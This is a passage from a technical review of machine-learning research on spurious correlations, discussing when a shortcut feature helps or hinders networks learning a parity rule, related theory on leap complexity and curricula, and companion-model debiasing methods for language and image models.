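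They compared it with a generative classifier, which estimates how likely a comment's words are under each label and chooses the label that makes them most likely. Its gradients stayed at similar levels for both groups and did not vanish. With the same design and number of weights, the generative classifier reached 61.4% worst-group accuracy, against 35.7% for the ordinary one, but its average accuracy was lower (79.8% against 91.4%). The two methods differ in more than saturation, so the comparison does not isolate its effect, but it provides no evidence that a network benefits when its majority examples stop contributing to the gradient.

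*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also gives theoretical support for the early part of Chou and Hoang's account. It analyses a case in which the shortcut is prominent and predictive enough for the network to learn it faster than the true rule. For a period at the start of training, the expected loss stays below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability) for the majority group and above it for the minority group. A shortcut can therefore create a gap between the groups' losses, but this gap appears both in networks that fail and in those that succeed.

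### Why a high ratio does not show a push towards the rule

The gradient ratio of about 9 in the one-layer networks has a simpler explanation, which needs only the definition of a stationary point. This is a state in which the average training gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops changing the weights. Let g₁ be the average gradient of the consistent training examples and g₂ that of the counterexamples. Ignoring weight decay, a stationary point requires

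r g₁ + (1 − r) g₂ = 0, and therefore g₂ = −(r/(1 − r)) g₁.

Unless both gradients are zero, they must point in opposite directions, and the counterexamples' gradient must be r/(1 − r) times as long as the other. This holds whatever the network has learned. The predicted cosine similarity is therefore −1, and the predicted length ratio is 2.33 at r = 0.7 and 9 at r = 0.9.

The one-layer, one-head networks match these predictions closely, with ratios of 2.37 and 8.84 and cosine similarities of −0.95 and −0.98. Nearly all of them were stuck on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang also derive r/(1 − r), by counting examples, and treat it as the minimum amplification of the counterexamples' signal. At a stationary point, however, the amplification only makes up for the small number of counterexamples, so the two groups' total gradients cancel and the network's weights do not change.

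The network may not learn the true rule even though the pull of 0.18 towards it is still present when the network's confidence in the shortcut has settled. That pull acts on the network's output, but training can change only the weights. If no small change in the weights would bring the output closer to the true rule, the network stays where it is. Parity makes this likely because a partial calculation of the sum does not help predict the label. An extra layer may provide a route to the true rule that a one-layer network lacks, which would fit Chou and Hoang's view of capacity. The gradient ratio cannot show whether such a route exists.

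The ratios near 1 at r = 0.5 are not informative either. If the shortcut does not predict the label, there is no general reason for one group to be harder than the other, so their gradients should be about the same length whether or not the network learns the rule. The cosine similarity of 0.12 in the balanced two-layer networks is more informative, because it means that some changes to the weights would have reduced the loss on both test sets, yet training did not make them. One possible reason is that the networks had memorised their training examples, which would leave only small training gradients.

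### The three-class results

Saturation is especially hard to reconcile with the results on the three-class task in which the first number's remainder is the shortcut. At r = 0.5, a network that uses only the shortcut minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 0.5 to the shortcut's answer and 0.25 to each of the other two. Its loss on a consistent example is then 0.69, compared with 1.10 for guessing uniformly among the three classes. The consistent examples are therefore far from saturated, yet 51 of the 60 two-layer networks learned the rule.

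Chou and Hoang suggest that below the chance ratio the counterexamples saturate instead, which amplifies the consistent examples. But at r = 0.15 a network that knows only how the shortcut relates to the label still has a loss of 0.86 on the counterexamples. Neither paper makes these calculations for three classes, but they follow from the same assumption of a calibrated shortcut predictor:

| | r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
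|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on consistent examples | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Loss on counterexamples | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Gradient ratio at a stationary point | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Successes out of 30 (two layers, two heads) | 28 | 0 | 27 |

The predicted gradient ratio rises steadily, while the number of successes falls to zero and rises again. At r = 0.5 the two groups' gradients would be equal in length, the condition that Chou and Hoang associate with failure in the two-class task. Dividing each gradient ratio by its value at the chance ratio changes 0.18, 0.50 and 1.00 to 0.35, 1 and 2. This restores the symmetry, but a twofold change would have to produce 27 successes when a ninefold change produced 23 in the two-class task. Chou and Hoang measured gradients only in the two-class task with the largest number as the shortcut, so there are no three-class measurements to compare with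 these predictions.

### Replies and a possible test

The best reply to the three-class objection is that a network can learn more than the shortcut before it learns the rule. Chou and Hoang's networks train on the same sequences thousands of times and could memorise many of them. At r = 0.5, a network that uses the shortcut gives the right label a probability of 0.5 on consistent examples but only 0.25 on counterexamples. The network might therefore fit the consistent examples first, and the counterexamples would then dominate the training signal for a while.

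This would save the hypothesis but change it, since memorisation would now cause the saturation and the shortcut would affect only the order in which examples saturate. Li and colleagues think ordinary classifiers go on to memorise the counterexamples, so the revised hypothesis would also need to explain why this network does not. Chou and Hoang could check the first part by recording the loss on each group of training examples, because their test sets cannot reveal memorisation.

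A second reply is that the two-layer networks exceed the ratio of 9 expected at a stationary point. At r = 0.9 the ratio averaged 16.8 with two heads per layer. With one head per layer it averaged 26.7, but a few very high values raised that average, and the median was 12.1. If the training gradients had the same ratio, 16.8 would mean that the counterexamples contributed almost twice as much in total as the consistent examples. The networks would then not be at a stationary point, and the counterexamples would dominate.

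But the 16.8 figure has a standard deviation of 12.7, and it comes from the end of training, when the ratio may reflect networks having already found the rule. At r = 0.7, the two-layer, two-head networks averaged 2.57, barely above the predicted 2.33, yet 13 of the 30 found the rule. A large excess at the end of training is therefore not necessary for success, though a brief one may have occurred earlier.

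To test whether dominance causes the reorganisation, researchers could take two-layer networks at r = 0.9 that have learned the shortcut but not yet the rule, make three copies of each, and train all three on the same data. One copy would train as usual. In the capped copy, the researchers would shrink the counterexamples' total gradient whenever it exceeded that of the consistent examples. In the control copy, they would shrink both groups' gradients so that the overall gradient was as small as in the capped copy. If the saturation hypothesis is right, the capped copies should learn the rule less often than the control copies. If they learn it equally often, the dominance of the counterexamples is probably a by-product of learning the rule.

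## Second explanation: the shortcut is a part of the rule

If a spurious correlation improves generalisation, the improvement may come from the parts of the network that have learned the shortcut. In Chou and Hoang's task, those parts can perform some of the computation that the true rule requires.

### The step that both rules need

One way to find the parity of a sum is to mark each number as odd or even, count the odd ones, and check whether that count is odd. The sequence 6, 13, 2, 9, 11 contains three odd numbers, so its sum is odd. The largest-number shortcut also needs the marking step, because a network has to pick out the 13 and mark it as odd.

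A new network cannot do this. It receives 13 as one of 20 symbols, and nothing indicates that 13 has more in common with 9 than with 12. During training, it has to form a parity encoding by adjusting its internal values for each symbol until the odd numbers differ consistently from the even ones.

On balanced data, gradient descent has little reason to build a parity encoding. Marking the numbers does not lower the loss until the network can also check the count, and learning to check the count does not lower the loss until the network has marked the numbers. A small calculation shows how this slows learning. Suppose a calculation has three parts with strengths a, b and c, the network's output is abc, and the correct output is 1. The squared error is (1 − abc)², and its slope with respect to a is

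−2bc(1 − abc).

If all three strengths start at 0.1, the slope is about −0.02. If b is already 1, the slope is about −0.2, so a initially grows ten times as fast.

A shortcut at r = 0.9 makes the encoding useful by itself, because marking a single number as odd or even gives the right label 90% of the time. The network can build the encoding while it learns the shortcut, then reuse it for the sum.

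If this is what happens, the first-number shortcut should help more than the largest-number one. Each of the 20 numbers comes first in about 5% of randomly drawn sequences, or roughly 820 of 16,384. But 19 is the largest number in 23% of sequences, while 5 is the largest in only 0.15%, or about 24 of 16,384. The largest-number shortcut therefore trains the network much less to encode small numbers, which must also be encoded to compute the sum.

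Chou and Hoang's success counts fit this prediction. At r = 0.7, two-layer networks found the rule in 36 of 60 runs with the first-number shortcut and 21 of 60 with the largest-number shortcut. At r = 0.9, the counts were 43 and 39, and in the three-class tasks at r = 0.5, they were 51 and 5. However, the first number is also easier to locate than the largest, which could also explain these differences.

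### Evidence from the attention heads

One part of an attention head determines which positions it reads from, and another determines what information it passes on. Chou and Hoang measured both in the task where the shortcut is the largest number. For the first part, they calculated the rank correlation between a number's size and how strongly the head favours it. A value of 1 means that the head always favours larger numbers. For the second, they calculated the rank correlation between what the head passes on and whether the number is odd. This correlation cannot exceed 0.867, because parity has only two values.

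| Network | r | Preference for large numbers (peak) | Preference for large numbers (end) | Parity encoding (at that peak) | Parity encoding (later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

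The last column gives the value at the first success for networks that found the rule, and at the end of training for those that did not.

When the two-layer networks at r = 0.9 favoured large numbers most strongly, their parity encoding was already close to the maximum. The encoding remained as the preference for large numbers weakened. We would expect this pattern from reuse, where the head keeps passing on parity but starts reading it from more positions. On a sample sequence, successful runs ended with an average of 22% of their attention on the largest number, close to an even share among five numbers, while unsuccessful runs ended with 62%.

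The first-number shortcut gave similar results. At the end of training, the parity encoding averaged 0.81 in two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9 and 0.13 in balanced ones. At r = 0.9, attention to the first position peaked at 67%, then fell to 31% by the time the networks learned the rule.

But an encoding is not enough to find the rule. The one-layer networks at r = 0.9 reached 0.74, and none of the 30 succeeded. They kept favouring the largest number, and their encoding weakened. A network in this state still has to learn to read all five numbers and check how many are odd.

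It is less clear whether a network needs the encoding. Ten of the 30 balanced one-layer, one-head runs found the rule, yet their average encoding at that point was −0.06. This average may be misleading, because a network with a value of −0.8 separates odd from even as well as one with 0.8, and the standard deviation of 0.57 is consistent with a mix of both. The low value of 0.29 in the balanced two-layer networks is also uncertain. Chou and Hoang located the parity direction using only consistent examples, which may have missed the encoding in a network that had not learned to predict the label.

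These measurements also cannot show that the encoding caused the later success. A direct test would be to give a network the encoding in advance and see whether it learns the rule more easily.

### A transformer in which rival strategies share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a different task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character for the transformer to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept its label throughout training.

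A network could solve this task in two ways. It could match the third character to one of the earlier two and copy the label next to it, which is a form of in-context learning. Or it could remember which label belonged to the third character and look for that label in the sequence. The networks learned matching first and later replaced it with recall.

Both strategies end with the second layer attending to a label and copying it to the output. Only the first layer changed when the networks switched strategies. To confirm this, the researchers took copies of a network from different points in training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. This made little difference to the behaviour of copies taken after the initial learning phase.

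They then assigned new labels to the characters in every sequence, so that matching still worked but recall did not. The networks took much longer to learn matching than before. When the researchers copied in the second layer and output weights from a normally trained network and froze them, the networks learned matching quickly. As in the parity task, the networks learned one strategy more easily when another also worked on the training data.

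The supplied weights might have been useful because the normally trained network had used matching earlier. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weights from a network whose training data allowed only recall. These weights helped only if they came from a point between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. The researchers suggest that later weights had become too specialised. When they switched a network that had fully learned recall to the ordinary data, it never learned matching.

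Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition". They reproduce it in a small mathematical model that extends the product of a, b and c above. Each strategy is a product of three vectors, two of which it shares with the other strategy. Learning the shared vectors helps both strategies, but a penalty for keeping both of the unshared vectors eventually eliminates one strategy.

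This supports the idea that a network can reuse parts of one strategy for another. It also suggests that the one-layer networks at r = 0.9 might have failed because their encoding had become too specialised for the shortcut, though the lack of a second layer would explain the failure just as well. The analogy is limited because matching and recall both gave the right answer on every training example, so neither was a spurious shortcut. Also, the strategy that networks learned more slowly helped the faster one, whereas in the parity task networks learn the shortcut first.

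### How a correlated ingredient shortens the search

A correlation could help even if the network received each number already marked as odd or even. Let each input be +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. The label is then the product of all five:

y = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

One can measure how well a group of inputs predicts the label by multiplying the inputs together, multiplying that product by the label, and averaging the result over the data. The average is 1 if the product always matches the label and 0 if the product is unrelated to it.

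The five inputs form 31 possible groups. At r = 0.5, the average is 0 for every group except the full set of five.

Now suppose that x₁ is the shortcut and r = 0.9. Since x₁ times itself is always 1, the label times x₁ equals x₂x₃x₄x₅. This product is +1 in 90% of the data and −1 in 10%, which gives an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The table compares this with a shortcut on a sixth input, x₆, that plays no part in the rule:

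| Group of inputs | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9, shortcut is x₁ | r = 0.9, shortcut is x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x₆ alone | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ to x₅ together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any other group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that has learned to use x₁ needs four more inputs to reach the true rule, while one that has learned to use x₆ instead still needs all five.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. When a hidden unit's weights are small, the initial push on its weight for one relevant input is roughly proportional to the product of its weights on the others. If the four other weights are all 0.1, the push is proportional to 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. If the unit already has a weight of about 1 on x₁, the push on each of the remaining weights is proportional to 0.1³, or 0.001, ten times as strong.

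Learning the shortcut also has a cost, because it multiplies the pull towards the true rule by 4r(1 − r). The net effect, relative to balanced data, is:

| r | Shortcut is part of the rule | Shortcut is a separate input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

By this estimate, a correlation of 0.9 would speed up the search if the shortcut were part of the rule and slow it down if it were not. The predicted slowdown agrees with the delays that Qiu and colleagues measured with separate inputs. At a correlation of 0.99, both kinds of shortcut do harm because counterexamples are too rare.

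The estimate leaves out the time a network takes to learn the shortcut, which grows as r approaches 0.5. This may be why it predicts a larger benefit at r = 0.7 than at 0.9, when Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks actually succeeded more often at 0.9. The factor of ten also depends on the assumed starting weight of 0.1.

The easier-search explanation fits the three-class results better than the saturation hypothesis does. When the shortcut is the first number, its remainder gives some information about the label at both r = 0.15 and r = 0.50. At the chance ratio of 1/3, no group of fewer than five numbers gives any information about the label. Two-layer networks succeeded at ratios above and below 1/3 but failed at 1/3. The same argument applies when the shortcut is the largest number, but the networks gained little in that case.

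### A measure of the largest step

Mathematicians have studied the size of such steps for functions of independent inputs. Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products. One can put these products in order and count how many new inputs each one adds. The leap complexity of the function is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes that largest count as small as possible. For example:

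| Function | Leap complexity |
|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 4 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 |

In the second function, the single inputs come first, so the last product adds no new inputs. In the third, the last product adds z₄, z₅, z₆ and z₇ at once.

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied functions that depend on only a few of d inputs. They asked which of these functions a very wide two-layer network trained with SGD can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. They proved that the function must have a leap complexity of 1, and that the network can learn nearly all functions with this property. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has a leap complexity of 1, but the product z₁z₂z₃ alone does not.

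Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjectured that the number of training steps grows as dᴸ⁻¹ when the leap complexity L is at least 2. They proved a version of this for certain functions of normally distributed inputs and a simplified form of training. A product of 2k inputs would take about d²ᵏ⁻¹ steps. If k is at least 2, adding the product of k of those inputs to the function would reduce this to about dᵏ⁻¹, because a network could learn the shorter product first.

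One of their simulations resembles a shortcut followed by a five-way parity. The function was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, out of 100. The network learned z₁ first. Its error then stayed level until it learned the product of five, with similar plateaus before each longer product. Under the conjecture, a product of five inputs takes about d⁴ steps to learn by itself and about d³ if the function also contains z₁. For 100 inputs, including z₁ would cut the number of steps a hundredfold, ignoring constant factors.

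These results do not apply directly to a spurious correlation. The proofs assume that the inputs are independent, but raising r to 0.9 makes the product x₂x₃x₄x₅ equal to +1 in 90% of the data. Raising r also leaves the leap complexity at 5, because the true rule is still a single product of five inputs and the definition of leap complexity does not depend on how the data are sampled.

Chou and Hoang's task also differs from the theory because all five of its numbers matter, whereas much of the difficulty in the theory comes from finding the few relevant inputs among many. Leap complexity therefore makes it plausible that a correlated ingredient helps, but it does not predict how often their networks should succeed.

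### Hidden variables that vary together

*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) analyses data in which a correlation does come from the inputs themselves. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the task is to distinguish a class of pure noise from a class in which two hidden variables shift each input along two fixed directions, u and v.

The variable for u is normally distributed, so inputs in this class have a higher variance along u than noise does. The variable for v is always +1 or −1. After rescaling, the inputs have the same variance along v as noise, but they tend to cluster around two points. A network can therefore detect u from the variance of the data, but to detect v it needs statistics that depend on fourth powers, which are much harder to learn from.

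They studied a single artificial neuron trained by SGD on a new example at each step. The neuron needed about d log² d examples to find the direction u. To find the direction v, it needed about d³ examples if the hidden variables were independent. If the variables were positively correlated, about d log² d examples were enough to find both u and v.

The reason is similar to the rough calculation for parity. At the start of training, the neuron's alignment with each direction is typically about 1/√d. Without the correlation, its alignment with v grows at a rate proportional to the cube of that alignment. The correlation adds a term to this rate that is proportional to the neuron's alignment with u. Ignoring constant factors, the added term is initially d times as large as the cubic one.

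The drop from d³ to d log² d examples overstates the effect, because the two results use different learning rates. At a learning rate low enough for a direct comparison, the neuron needs at least about d³ examples without the correlation and about d² log² d with it. For d = 128, again ignoring constants, the saving shrinks from a factor of about 700 to about 5. The proof covers only the part of training in which the neuron searches for the two directions, and it requires the neuron's alignments with u and v to start with the same sign, which happens in about half of runs.

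Bardone and Goldt also simulated a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and inputs of 128 numbers. The network took more than a million steps to start using the higher-order statistics when the hidden variables were independent, but only about 10,000 when the variable for v always had the same sign as the one for u. The starting signs caused no difficulty, probably because some of the many hidden units always began with the right signs.

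The correlation also makes v visible in the covariances of the data, so the network could have found v without using higher-order statistics. To check whether it had, the researchers tested the network on artificial data with the same means and covariances but no higher-order structure. Its performance on this data diverged from its performance on the real task after about 10,000 steps, so by then it was using higher-order statistics. A rough estimate of v seems to have helped it learn them.

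They report that making the directions u and v overlap, without correlating the hidden variables, did not speed up learning. Shared inputs are therefore not enough. Likewise, the two-layer networks failed on the parity task at r = 0.5, where the first number is part of the rule but gives no information about the label.

The easy direction does not have to be part of the hard one either, since the result holds when u and v are at right angles. This is consistent with the calculation for a sixth input, which predicted harm from a separate shortcut, because x₆ is correlated only with the final label and not with any individual input that the rule needs. In Bardone and Goldt's data, the easy hidden variable is correlated with the hard one. A shortcut outside the rule might therefore help if it predicts both the label and one of the variables the rule uses.

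However, their result is about speed, not out-of-distribution generalisation. The extra spread along u also distinguishes the classes in the test data, so u is not a spurious feature.

### Learning parity from biased inputs

Researchers can also make every input in a parity rule informative about the label. Suppose that each input is +1 with a probability of 99%. The label, which is the product of five inputs, is then usually +1. If the first input is −1, the label is usually −1, because the other four are rarely negative. Each of the five inputs has a correlation of about 0.43 with the label, while irrelevant inputs have none.

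Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, used this to make parity easier to learn. Their training data mixed a small fraction of biased lists with lists in which +1 and −1 were equally likely. Under the curriculum, a network trained on the biased lists first and then on all the data, whereas standard training presented the same data in random order.

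In the main experiments, the label was the product of 5 inputs out of 100, and the network had four hidden layers. The researchers repeated each setting with 10 random seeds. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed, and of the fractions of biased lists they tried, 1% gave the largest reduction. At that fraction, 100,000 examples were enough for the network to learn every product they tried. With very few biased lists, standard training needed about a million.

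When the network received new examples at every step, the number of training steps the curriculum needed did not depend on the fraction of biased lists. Standard training took longer as biased lists became rarer. When half the lists were biased, the curriculum was worse than standard training.

Abbe and colleagues also proved that the curriculum helps networks learn products of at least six inputs when biased lists are rare enough. A two-layer network can learn the product in roughly d steps with the curriculum, but no fully connected network of similar size can learn it in that many steps without the curriculum if its gradients are slightly noisy. The proof for the curriculum assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other with a special loss function, but the experiments needed neither.

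The curriculum was less useful for more complicated rules. When the target was a sum of two products with no inputs in common, it mainly helped the network learn the shorter product. It hardly helped with a target that combined x₁x₂ with the product of the first six inputs. Standard training can already find x₁x₂ fairly easily, and learning it still leaves a leap of four to the six-input product.

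The biased lists support the idea that informative inputs make parity easier to find, but they are not spurious shortcuts. They make all the relevant inputs predictive, whereas Chou and Hoang's sampling makes only one predictive. Their networks also received the correlated data throughout training, in no particular order.

Parity seems to be hard only when the inputs are almost perfectly balanced. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) shifted the average of each input by a random amount. They proved that most functions of a few inputs then have a leap complexity of 1, and a two-layer network can learn any such function from about d² examples. An accidental bias in real data might therefore provide some of the help that a shortcut provides in a carefully balanced experiment.

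The range 0 to 10 has one more even number than odd, but this bias is too small to explain why Chou and Hoang's balanced networks succeeded on that range. In randomly drawn sequences, it gives each number a correlation of about 0.00007 with the parity of the sum, while chance alone would produce correlations of about 0.008 in 16,384 examples. If the smaller range helped because the networks had fewer numbers to encode, that would fit the reuse hypothesis.

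### Experiments that could separate the explanations

There are now three possible explanations. The network may reuse a parity encoding, the correlated ingredient may shorten the search, or the counterexamples may come to dominate the gradient, which is the saturation hypothesis. All three predict a benefit in Chou and Hoang's main task, but they predict different results from changing the shortcut or giving the network part of the answer.

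Researchers could change the shortcut to one unrelated to parity, such as whether the first number is 10 or more. They could select training sequences so that first numbers of 10 or more usually go with an odd sum and smaller ones with an even sum. At r = 0.9, this shortcut would be as predictive as the original. But each group contains as many odd numbers as even ones, so the shortcut would not teach a network to encode parity, and the parity of the first number would still not predict the label. Any benefit could then come only from the dominance of the counterexamples.

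A second change would add a sixth number to each sequence, which is left out of the sum but whose parity matches the label in 90% of training examples. A transformer uses the same initial values for a given number, such as 17, wherever it appears, so an encoding learned from the sixth number would also be available for the other five. The reuse explanation therefore predicts a benefit, but the easier-search explanation does not, because a network that has learned the shortcut still has to combine the other five numbers.

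Researchers could also supply the parity encoding directly. They would train a network to classify single numbers as odd or even, copy its encoding into new networks, and train those on balanced sequences. If the missing encoding was the main obstacle, the new networks should often learn the rule at r = 0.5. A control group should receive an encoding from a network trained to separate large numbers from small ones, in case any earlier training helps. Since Singh and colleagues found that weights could be too specialised to reuse, it would make sense to try encodings from several stages of training.

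The reverse experiment would use inputs of +1 and −1, which would remove the need for an encoding. The label would be the product of 5 inputs out of perhaps 20, and one of those five would be the shortcut. If raising r still helped, reuse of a parity encoding could not be the reason.

| Experiment | Reuse of the encoding | Easier search | Dominant counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut is the size of the first number | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
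| Shortcut is the parity of a sixth number outside the sum | Benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
| Balanced data, with the parity encoding supplied | Rule often found | Rule seldom found | Rule seldom found |
| Inputs of +1 and −1, with the shortcut inside the product | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit |

Qiu and colleagues tried something close to the last experiment, but with the shortcut outside the product. Learning slowed, although the counterexamples should have dominated there too. This counts against dominance as a sufficient explanation, at least for networks trained with SGD. Training both versions with AdamW, with only the shortcut's place inside or outside the product changed, would show whether the overlap or the optimiser accounts for the difference.

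More than one explanation may be correct. For example, the supplied encoding might raise the success rate on balanced data from 0% to 40%, and a correlation might then raise it to 80%. The missing encoding would then explain part of the original failure, and easier search or dominant counterexamples would explain the rest. The experiment with the size of the first number would help decide between the last two explanations.

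## Shortcuts supplied during training and removed afterwards

Chou and Hoang's networks had to store the shortcut and the true rule in the same weights. Developers can instead supply the shortcut separately during training, through a second model, a small set of extra weights or a sentence in the prompt, and remove this addition before testing. Because the shortcut is already supplied, training puts little pressure on the main model to learn it.

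### Companion models

In 2019, two groups published a version of this method for language tasks. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a companion model that could use only the shortcut. They then froze it and trained the main model on the full input, adding the two models' log-probabilities for each class:

combined score = log p + log b.

Here p is the main model's probability for the class and b is the companion's. Converting the scores to probabilities is equivalent to multiplying p by b for each class and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The loss depends on the combined prediction, but training changes only the main model, which makes predictions without the companion at test time.

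In the cows and camels example at r = 0.9, a companion that sees only the background gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand. Suppose that the main model looks at a cow on sand and gives "cow" a probability of 0.8:

| | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Companion | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Combined prediction | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The combined prediction is wrong, so the loss is large and training makes the main model more confident in predictions based on the animal's body. The main model must give the correct class a probability above 0.9 to outweigh the companion. For a cow on grass, the same output from the main model gives a combined probability of 0.97, so there is little error to correct.

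Copying the shortcut would increase the main model's loss. If the main model gives both animals 0.5, the combined prediction is the same as the companion's, with an average loss of 0.469 bits per picture. If the main model instead copies the companion and gives 0.9 to the animal predicted from the background, the combined confidence rises to 0.988. This is too high for a rule that fails on one picture in ten, so the average loss rises to 0.65 bits.

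Clark and colleagues tested the method on pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They added a token to the start of the second sentence. In one version it indicated the right label in 80% of training examples, and in another in only 3%, well below the chance ratio of 1/3. The companion saw only this token. Accuracy on test pairs with random tokens was:

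| Training method | r = 0.8 | r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Companion model | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Ordinary training with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting gave less weight to examples that the companion classified well. This hardly helped at r = 0.03, because the companion could rule out one class but gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

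The last row is a baseline at the chance ratio. Most work on these methods lacks one. At r = 0.8, the companion recovered about 7 of the 9.6 points lost to the correlation, but the main model still did worse than one trained with an uninformative token. The companion therefore reduced reliance on the shortcut, but there is no sign that the correlation improved learning of the true rule.

A companion could also help explain Chou and Hoang's result. Researchers could train one on the largest number alone, then train a two-layer network alongside it at r = 0.9. From the start, the counterexamples would have much larger losses than the consistent examples, so the saturation hypothesis predicts that the network would still often find the rule. But the network would no longer have to learn the shortcut itself, so any benefit from reusing the parity encoding or from an easier search should mostly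 disappear.

### What the companion has to capture

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, combined the models in the same way but assumed less knowledge of the shortcut. They started the second sentence with a label's name, which was correct in a fraction p of training examples and random in the rest. Their companion model read the whole second sentence.

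At p = 0.9, or r of about 0.93 counting chance matches, ordinary training reduced accuracy by about 20% on test data with random names. Training with the companion reduced it by at most about 5%. At r = 1, the main model did no better than chance under either method. The companion already predicted every training label, so the main model received no gradient.

A companion can also absorb too much. He and colleagues tried one that saw all the words in both sentences but not their order. It scored 81.2% by itself on ordinary test data, so it had learned much of the real task as well as the shortcuts. The main models, tested without their companions on the same kind of data, scored as follows:

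| Training method | BERT, a pretrained language model | A smaller network that ignores word order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Companion reads the second sentence | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| Companion reads all the words, unordered | 84.7% | 62.6% |

BERT could use word order to do what the companion could not, but the smaller network had little left to learn.

When the companion fits the shortcut closely, the gains on shifted data can be large. One test used sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". After ordinary training, BERT nearly always labelled the second sentence as following from the first. When He et al. used a companion built mainly on word overlap, BERT's F1 score rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on pairs where the second sentence didn't follow, and from 67.2 to 77.4 on pairs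 where it did. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Both scores rose, so BERT had not merely reversed the shortcut. A cruder method, which deleted every training example that the unordered-words companion classified correctly, did reverse it, with scores of 66.4 and 5.4. The companion thus led BERT to make better use of sentence structure. But BERT may already have learned the relevant features in pretraining, as Kirichenko and colleagues' bird networks had. The experiment also has no baseline at the chance ratio.

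Removing the companion can also expose errors in the main model. In another of Clark and colleagues' tests, a second token showed whether the first was reliable or random. When the first token was random, the main model learned to cancel the companion's misleading prediction. Without the companion, this correction biased the main model against whichever class the first token indicated, giving that class an average probability of 22.5% instead of 33%.

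Clark and colleagues fixed this by letting the main model adjust the companion's influence on each example. The average probability returned to 34.5%, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. On some real datasets, however, the main model reduced the companion's influence almost to zero and could learn the shortcut itself, so the researchers added a penalty that prevented this. On a reading test with added misleading sentences, F1 rose from 42.5 with ordinary training to 51.8, but on the original test it fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the shifted test sets, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

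These companion models all required someone to know roughly where the shortcut was. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) proposes finding suspect examples with a network too simple to learn the intended task. Training the main network then puts less weight on the examples that this simple network classifies confidently. The method assumes that the true rule is hard to learn, so it will also reduce the weight of any examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

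### Pose and expression in generated portraits

Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to image generators in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*. They trained adapters, which are small modules added to a frozen generator, to reproduce a particular person's appearance. During training, the adapter receives the person's face from a photograph and helps the generator reconstruct that photograph. An ordinary adapter learns to copy the pose and expression along with the face. If the person was smiling, the generator may then produce a smile even when the user asks for a snarl.

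To prevent this, the researchers supplied the pose and expression through ControlNet, an existing module that guides a generator with maps of these features. They kept it frozen while training the adapter and removed it afterwards. In a second version, they instead used a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights, which they first trained on the photograph collection to absorb the collection's style and lighting.

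| Adapter | Similarity to the person's face | Similarity of expression | Error in head pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.715 | 0.347 | 16.1° |
| With LoRA carrier | 0.671 | 0.458 | 13.3° |
| With ControlNet carrier | 0.712 | 0.580 | 12.7° |

The last two columns compare each image with one from the generator without the adapter. With ControlNet, the adapter interfered less with pose and expression but captured the face no better. The LoRA carrier reduced facial similarity, so it may have absorbed some of the information the adapter needed. For adapters trained on whole bodies, facial similarity rose from 0.573 to 0.586 with ControlNet, which is weak evidence of better learning.

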